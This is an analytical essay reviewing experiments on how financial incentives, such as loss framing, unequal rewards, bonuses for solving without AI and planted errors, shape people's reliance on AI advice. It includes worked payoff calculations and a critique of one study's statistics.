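Loss framing may also affect whether people want an AI's help. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025, *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*) let people delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, people strongly preferred the human, even after seeing the AI do better. When poor performance cost them money, they chose the human and the AI about equally often. The pattern held across tasks and amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to people paying closer attention to their situation.

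Bizer and colleagues found the reverse among 200 students in Germany. Half earned €5 from a tedious coding task and then risked losing €3 of it on an investment. The other half earned €2 and could gain another €3. To make the investment, each student chose either an algorithm with a 70% chance of the better outcome or a human expert with a 60% chance. In both groups, the average final payment was €4.10 with the algorithm and €3.80 with the expert. Among students who could gain money, 91% chose the algorithm, compared with only 77% of those who could lose it.

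Under gain framing, one group strongly favoured the human and the other strongly favoured the algorithm. Loss framing weakened both preferences. This similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks differed and only the German students are known to have received exact odds. Participants in these experiments decided who should do the task, so the results are only weak evidence of how carefully they would check advice.

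### Higher rewards for one kind of correct answer

In many jobs, a false alarm and a missed case have very different consequences. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people take such differences into account. Workers on Mechanical Turk read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether police would arrest them again within three years. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing an AI's prediction and its estimate of the probability. The experiment also tested whether people rely more on an AI that tends to agree with them (homophily).

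Wrong predictions earned nothing. Suppose that T is the reward for correctly predicting re-arrest, N is the reward for correctly predicting no re-arrest, and p is the chance of re-arrest. Predicting re-arrest earns p × T on average, and predicting no re-arrest earns (1 − p) × N. A worker who wants the most money should therefore predict re-arrest when

p ≥ N / (T + N)

| Scheme | Correct "re-arrest" | Correct "no re-arrest" | Best threshold for predicting re-arrest |
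|---|---|---|---|
| More for re-arrest | 36 cents | 18 cents | 33% |
| Equal | 27 cents | 27 cents | 50% |
| More for no re-arrest | 18 cents | 36 cents | 67% |

For a defendant with a 45% chance of re-arrest, the first scheme pays an average of 16.2 cents for predicting re-arrest and 9.9 cents for predicting no re-arrest, even though re-arrest is the less likely outcome. The same rule applies when one mistake is worse than another. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donor kidneys, assumes in its main results that wrongly keeping a kidney in the standard sequence is twice as bad as wrongly taking it out. The best policy is then to keep it in only if the chance that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

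Workers did not move towards these thresholds. Before they saw the AI's advice, they predicted re-arrest in 57% to 59% of cases under every scheme. The schemes also had no detectable effect on how often workers agreed with the AI or switched to its answer.

Ignorance of the rewards can't explain this. Workers answered questions about the rewards before and after the task and saw a reminder with every case. At the end, 90% reported the amounts correctly. The analysis also left out the 369 of 862 recruits who had failed attention checks. When asked how much the rewards had affected their predictions, 60% of the workers with unequal rewards who answered said slightly or not at all.

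The workers gave up a noticeable sum by ignoring the rewards. About 40% of the defendants had been re-arrested, so a worker under the third scheme who always predicted no re-arrest would earn 21.6 cents a case. Workers earned roughly 16 cents a case if they were right about 58% of the time, as their accuracy earlier in the session suggests. The difference over the 15 paid cases is nearly 90 cents.

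Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the rewards were too small, although they had already raised them after a pilot on loan repayments found no effect. Another possible reason is that the task asked for a prediction. To follow the 33% threshold, a worker must say that a defendant will be re-arrested while believing the defendant probably won't be, and some people may see that as lying for money. Researchers could test this by asking people which action to take instead of what will happen.

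Unequal rewards should also affect which advice people check. Under the first scheme, a participant who accepts a wrong "no re-arrest" prediction misses out on 36 cents, compared with 18 cents for a wrong "re-arrest" prediction, so checking the first kind is worth up to twice as much effort. The measures of reliance combined both kinds of advice, so they could have hidden such a shift.

### Paying for accuracy or for more treatment

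A payment can also reward activity that does not help the person the activity is meant to serve. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024) studied this with 120 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 20 questions from a bank for the national medical licensing exam by choosing one or two medicines from five. The students knew that only one medicine was correct, so the researchers counted choosing two as overtreatment.

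The researchers assigned 40 students to each pay scheme. To represent the patient's interest, they also had the answer determine a donation to a charity for sick children. The table gives the payment for each question in yuan.

| Choice | Flat pay | Pay for more medicines | Pay aligned with the patient | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct medicine only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct and wrong medicine | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
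| One wrong medicine | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two wrong medicines | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second scheme, adding another medicine always earns the student 2 yuan more. Under the third, it costs the student 1.5 yuan if the medicine is wrong and earns 3 yuan if it is correct, so adding one pays only if its chance of being correct is above one in three. The donation follows the same rule.

Students first chose alone, then chose again after seeing a recommendation and an explanation from ChatGPT, which was right on about 74% of such questions.

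| Measure | Flat pay | Pay for more medicines | Pay aligned with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medicines, before advice | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| Two medicines, after advice | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |
| Correct medicine included, before | 56.3% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Correct medicine included, after | 77.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Correct medicine only, before | 41.1% | 24.3% | 48.3% |
| Correct medicine only, after | 64.3% | 45.3% | 69.1% |

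Paying for more medicines seems to improve accuracy if any choice that includes the right medicine counts as correct, but much of that improvement comes from having a second guess. By the stricter measure, students under this scheme did worst, both before and after the advice.

Students used the advice about equally often under all three pay schemes, changing their answer in line with the AI's recommendation on 47% to 49% of questions. The share of questions on which they chose only the correct medicine also rose by a similar amount under each scheme, 21 to 23 percentage points. Pay mainly affected whether they added a second medicine to the one they thought best.

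Wang and colleagues emphasise that overtreatment fell by 62% when pay matched the patient's interest, compared with 34% under flat pay. The difference makes sense, because a student whom the advice makes surer of one medicine has less reason to add a second. But the evidence for it is weak, as the extra reduction was not significant at the usual 5% level. The study also had no group that answered twice without AI advice, so part of every improvement may have come from reconsidering the question.

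A later version of the research tested 196 practising physicians. According to *AI support reduces unnecessary treatment and improves accuracy*, an article on HealthManagement.org, AI advice reduced the physicians' overtreatment most under flat pay, where the students had shown the smallest drop in percentage points. An AI recommendation raised the chance that a physician prescribed the recommended medicine by 26 to 28 percentage points, depending on the pay scheme. But both groups followed the advice about equally under every scheme.

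### A trial with three levels of penalty

A trial registered in August 2026 varies only the penalty, so it isolates the effect of penalties better than most of these experiments. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, planned to recruit 400 people on Prolific. Each participant counts objects in images under time pressure, in three modules of 30 tasks. Everyone earns 25 cents per correct answer, and the researchers randomly assign a penalty of 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents per error.

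Participants can get AI advice in one of the first two modules, chosen at random. They press one button to see the advice and can press another to copy it into their answer, so the researchers can separate looking at advice from adopting it. Participants also estimate how accurate the AI is and how many of their own answers were right. For the third module, they state the most they would pay for the AI's help. If a randomly drawn price between 5 cents and $1.05 is no higher than that amount, they get the help and pay the drawn price.

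The main hypotheses are that people will attempt more tasks when they have the AI, that they will offer more for it when the penalty is higher, and that those who think it improves their accuracy most will offer the most. None of these is about whether a higher penalty will make people check the advice more or copy it less. The registration gives 7 October 2026 as the planned end of data collection and contains no results.

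In the trial, the AI is right two-thirds of the time, so copying it without checking earns an average of 12.5 cents a task at the lowest penalty, 8.3 cents at the middle one and 4.2 cents at the highest. Catching and correcting one of the AI's errors is worth 37.5, 50 or 62.5 cents at those penalties. By contrast, in the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used, a wrong answer cost 10 cents and copying the AI usually lost money.

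The trial may have trouble detecting the predicted effect of higher penalties on what people offer for the AI's help. Suppose someone expects the AI to raise their accuracy by 10 percentage points, or three more right answers in a module. Its help is worth about $1.13 to them at the lowest penalty and $1.88 at the highest. Both amounts are above the maximum price of $1.05, so this person has no financial reason to offer more when the penalty is higher.

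The planned sample is large enough to detect an average change in accuracy of about 1.9 percentage points between the modules with and without AI. Each penalty level has only about 133 people, so small differences between levels are harder to detect. Under the same assumptions, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.7 points in the AI's effect on accuracy between two penalty levels.

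## Extra pay for answering without the AI

In the experiments described so far, a right answer earned the same pay whether a person took it from the AI or worked it out alone. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for right answers that people reach without the AI.

### How large the bonus should be

In the accept-or-solve model, a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs b, and solving alone takes effort worth c. The AI's accuracy is a and the worker's own accuracy is h. Let t be the extra pay for a right answer that the worker reaches alone. The value of accepting stays the same, and the value of solving becomes

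value of solving = h × (g + t) − (1 − h) × b − c

The worker now accepts the advice when

a ≥ h + (h × t − c) / (g + b)

The bias towards accepting disappears when h × t equals c, because the worker then accepts advice only from an AI at least as accurate as they are. The bonus that achieves this is

t = c / h

It has to exceed the cost of the effort because the worker receives it only for right answers.

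Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time alone, a right answer earns 6 pence with no penalty for errors, and the effort of solving is equivalent to losing 2 pence. Without a bonus for correct answers given without the AI, the worker accepts advice from any AI that is right more than about 47% of the time. A bonus of 2.5 pence (2/0.8) raises that minimum to 80%. A bonus of 5 pence would raise it to 113%, so the worker would reject advice even from a perfect AI.

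Employers would struggle to set the right bonus because effort and accuracy are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge. A bonus that corrects the worker's choice may also be too high for the employer. With the 2.5 pence bonus, the worker would spend 2 pence worth of effort to replace advice that is right 79% of the time with an answer that is right 80% of the time, which is worthwhile only if an error costs the employer at least £2.

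### Three ways to divide £1.80

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 US residents from Prolific, in three groups of 60. They used the task with 30 distorted photographs and a five-minute limit. Participants who chose "solve" instead of accepting the AI's label moved to a second screen, which showed 16 categories but no longer showed the label.

The table shows the pay for a right answer in each group.

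| Group | Accepted from the AI | Solved, AI confidence below 50% | Solved, AI confidence 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | 6p | 6p |
| Static bonus | 3p | 6p (3p + 3p) | 6p (3p + 3p) |
| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 9p (3p + 6p) | 3p |

Half of the photographs fell on each side of the 50% line, so the most anyone could earn was £1.80 in every group. To keep that maximum equal, the researchers halved the pay for accepting correct advice in both bonus groups. Participants with the static bonus earned no more for solving a picture than the baseline group did, so comparing those two groups shows the effect of paying less for accepting advice.

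The researchers chose the static bonus so that accepting everything and solving everything would both earn 45 pence if solving a picture took 20 seconds.

Participants were much faster than expected. The static group chose to solve most of the pictures and still completed about 27 on average, or one every 11 seconds. At that speed, a person who solves everything and is right half the time gives about 13.5 right answers, compared with 15 for someone who accepts everything. A reward of 5.4 pence and a bonus of 0.6 pence would have made the two strategies pay the same, so the 3 pence bonus was about five times too large by the researchers' method. Some participants may have been fast because they were copying the AI's labels, but copied labels earned the bonus too.

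### Less acceptance, similar accuracy

The table shows results for all the pictures, for the ten on which the AI does better than people, and for the ten on which people do better than the AI. Accuracy is the share of completed pictures that participants answered correctly.

| Measure | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, all pictures | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
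| Advice accepted where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Advice accepted where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed (of 30) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's advice, but mostly where the AI does better than people and its advice is worth taking. There, acceptance fell by 44 percentage points with the static bonus and 21 with the dynamic one. Where people do better, it fell by only 7 and 9 points respectively, because the baseline group already rejected most of that advice.

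Participants in the dynamic group accepted 10.1% of the labels when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it was not, so they clearly noticed when they could earn extra. The prominent notice offering extra pay for solving a picture may also have led them to doubt the AI's label. No group saw such a notice without the money, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the money.

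The dynamic group had higher accuracy but completed so few pictures that it gave the fewest right answers. Multiplying accuracy by pictures completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person in the dynamic group, 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 in the static group. An employer who wants the most right answers in a fixed time would have done best with the static bonus, although that group had the lowest accuracy.

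Participants with the dynamic bonus also rated the task as more mentally demanding than the baseline group did (about 4.6 versus 4.2 on average, p = 0.027). The static group's ratings were almost the same as the baseline group's. Holstein and colleagues estimate that mental load accounts for about 26% of the dynamic bonus's effect on the number of pictures completed, but the 95% interval for that share runs from −154% to 225%, which is too wide to show whether mental load helps explain why the group was slower.

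### Solving the picture or copying the label

Participants had just seen the AI's label when they chose "solve", so they could still enter it on the next screen. With the static bonus, this earned them 6 pence instead of 3 if the label was right. Holstein and colleagues call this gaming. Participants chose "solve" and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45.4% with the static bonus, 31.8% with the dynamic bonus and 17.3% in the baseline group.

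Final answers therefore followed the AI much more closely than the acceptance rates suggest. Adding the gamed answers to the accepted ones gives a rough measure of total agreement with the AI, which was only 7 to 9 percentage points lower with the static bonus than at baseline, and 14 to 16 points lower with the dynamic bonus. These are ranges because the gaming rates could be shares of all pictures or only of those that people chose to solve.

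A matching answer doesn't prove that someone copied, because a person and an AI can both recognise the same object. The baseline group had no financial reason to copy through the "solve" screen, yet some of its answers matched the AI's. The groups also chose to solve different pictures. Baseline participants who agreed with the AI could accept its label, but the static bonus gave participants a reason to choose "solve" even when they agreed. The bonus would therefore have made matches more common even if nobody had copied.

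There is still good evidence that the labels influenced many of the "solved" answers. On the ten pictures where the AI does better, the static group accepted under a third of the labels but was right 84.1% of the time. If the AI was right on all ten, as the selection method implies, the group was right about 77% of the time when it chose to solve. The researchers had picked these pictures because people who had not seen an AI label often disagreed about them. Participants may have copied the label, or the label may have helped them recognise an object they would otherwise have missed.

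On the pictures where people do better than the AI, copying its answers would lower accuracy. The static group accepted less of the bad advice on these pictures than the baseline group did, but was no more accurate. If the AI was wrong on all ten, the static group was right on about 57% of those it chose to solve, compared with 64% for the baseline group and 66% for the dynamic group. This would fit with copying, but rushing could also have caused it.

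Participants' comments show that some chose "solve" for the money. One wrote, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus", even when the AI was right. Another described taking the bonus when they were fairly sure and the AI agreed. Neither participant described entering a label without looking at the picture.

A better test would count matches only on pictures the AI got wrong. With 16 categories, someone working independently would seldom choose the same wrong label by chance, although people and AI systems sometimes make the same mistake. Measuring the time spent on the second screen would also help, since copying a remembered label takes only a moment.

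Part of the problem is that participants had no way to report that they had checked the label and agreed with it. Those who did this useful work could earn the bonus only by choosing "solve". *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead models a reward that rises with the amount of checking the employer can observe. In one calculation, a reward that covers a fifth of the cost of checking leads more workers to check the AI's output, and fewer workers produce worse work than they would without AI. The effects vary with workers' abilities. This result is theoretical, and workers could presumably fake some observable checking, for example by opening a source document without reading it.

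### How certain the accuracy results are

Overall accuracy differed very little between the groups. The static group was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the baseline group, and the dynamic group was 1.0 point more accurate. Both differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation. Holstein and colleagues nevertheless report them as highly significant, with t-values of −6.0 and 5.0. A t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, and a difference usually counts as significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2.

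With 60 people in each group, effects of this size should produce t-values of about −0.6 and 0.5. The reported t-value for the static bonus's effect on acceptance is −133, but the effect size implies about −9.

The researchers' weighting may explain the gap. They gave more weight to participants whose results they considered more precise, using

weight = pictures completed / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the participant's accuracy or acceptance rate. A typical participant's weight for accuracy is about 110, so the weights in a group of 60 add up to roughly 6,500. The reported t-values for accuracy are about what one would expect from 7,000 people per group. They would make sense if the software had counted each weight as that many separate people.

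Some software does treat weights this way. The documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics package, warns that its weighted t-test assumes the weights add up to the sample size. Holstein and colleagues do not name the software they used, so this remains a possible explanation.

The weights also distort the average acceptance rates. Suppose two participants each complete 25 pictures, and the first accepts one label while the second accepts half. Their plain average is 27%, but the first gets about 6.5 times as much weight, which pulls the weighted average down to 10%. Something similar probably happened in the static group. Its overall acceptance rate of 13.0% is lower than its rate for any of the three kinds of picture (15.4%, 17.7% and 29.7%), which is impossible for an ordinary average of the same answers.

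The fall in acceptance and the rise in matching answers with the static bonus are both large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the gains in accuracy are not. Even the 7.4-point improvement with the dynamic bonus on pictures where people do better has an implied t-value of only about 1.4, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 18 points better.

Holstein and colleagues also argue that the dynamic bonus worked by directing effort to the right pictures, because accuracy rose significantly only where a bonus was available. But the two gains were almost the same size, at 1.3 points above baseline on pictures with a bonus and 1.0 point on the others.

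### Relying on the AI's confidence

The dynamic bonus works as intended only if the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's scores so that, for example, labels with very high confidence would be right about 87.5% of the time. They warn that such adjustments work better for some models and subjects than for others.

Even with accurate scores, the scheme gives people little reason to look for mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. One in eight of the very-high-confidence labels would still be wrong, and correcting one earns 3 pence, half as much as in the baseline group. People are also least likely to suspect these mistakes. Low confidence shows only that the photograph is hard for the AI to label. It may be too distorted for people as well, in which case a bonus leads to more effort but few extra right answers.

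An employer whose AI gives reliable confidence scores may not need a bonus. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those uncertain cases had negligible benefit. If that holds elsewhere, an employer could withhold the prediction in such cases, so workers would have nothing to copy.

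### Paying only when the AI is wrong

For the trip-planning experiment, Kaur and colleagues considered rewarding accuracy only on questions that the AI gets wrong. Accepting advice would then never earn the bonus. But workers don't know in advance which advice is wrong, so the rule would reward them for rejecting advice in general.

Paying workers for each AI error they correct can reward rejecting all the AI's answers more than checking them carefully. In the invented example at the start, workers answered 100 yes/no questions with an AI that was right on 70. The careful checker caught 23 of the AI's 30 errors and scored 86. At 6 pence for each corrected error, that worker would earn £1.38. The worker who rejected everything scored only 30 but would earn £1.80, the most anyone could.

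Adding the reward to ordinary pay for right answers reduces the problem if the reward is small. Suppose every right answer earns 6 pence, plus the reward if the AI is wrong. With this 70% accurate AI, rejecting everything pays better than accepting everything once the reward exceeds 8 pence. With a 90% accurate AI, the reward would have to exceed 48 pence. Questions with many options reduce the problem further, because a worker who rejects the advice must also find the right answer.

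Kaur and colleagues also mention rewarding people who first disagree with the AI and end up with the right answer. People could game this too. Someone who knows the answer and expects the AI to give it could enter a wrong answer first, then switch to the right one after seeing the advice.

Workers tried to exploit a rule of this kind in an earlier project. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to find web pages that an automatic classifier would get wrong, such as hate speech it would label harmless. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misjudged. In an early version, a significant number submitted random pages and always claimed that the classifier was wrong, even when it was right. Trusted reviewers had to check the submissions before anyone received a bonus.

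The researchers then asked workers to look for one kind of error at a time and paid most for mistakes the classifier had made with high confidence. In the final version, 27% of the pages workers submitted as hidden hate speech exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a standard quality check. Workers chose which pages to submit, so the result doesn't show how well they would review advice that someone else had selected. The payment rule differs from the dynamic bonus, which pays most when the AI is unsure. Attenberg and colleagues could reward confident mistakes because they set the final payment after reviewers had found the right answer.

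### Planting errors to pay for checking

An employer who pays only for correcting the AI's mistakes has to know which of its answers were wrong. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) propose planting wrong advice on a random share of questions with known answers and paying workers a bonus when they correct it. Workers know that some advice is planted but not which.

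The proposal is meant to solve the problem that paying only for accuracy becomes very expensive as AI improves. Suppose checking a question takes effort worth 2 pence and catches every error. To make checking worthwhile, a right answer must earn at least 20 pence if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least £2 if it is wrong 1% of the time. In the second case, the employer pays almost all of the money for answers that were already right. Yin, Su and Li prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as the AI improves.

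If an employer plants errors in 10% of the questions and pays a 20 pence bonus for each planted error corrected, checking is worthwhile however accurate the AI is. The bonus costs the employer an average of 2 pence a question, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors.

The scheme fails if workers can recognise planted errors without checking, because they then have no reason to check the other answers. Yin, Su and Li suggest planting the AI's past mistakes, which look like its other answers. They tested the scheme only with simulated workers whose behaviour followed the model's assumptions.

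One of those assumptions is that workers never change right advice to wrong, although real reviewers often do. On two-option questions, a worker who rejects all the advice would collect every bonus for a planted error, just as under the rule that pays only when the AI is wrong. Employers could avoid this by also planting test questions with right advice and paying for accuracy on both kinds. If the test has equal numbers of each, accepting everything and rejecting everything both score 50%, so a worker has to tell good advice from bad to earn more.
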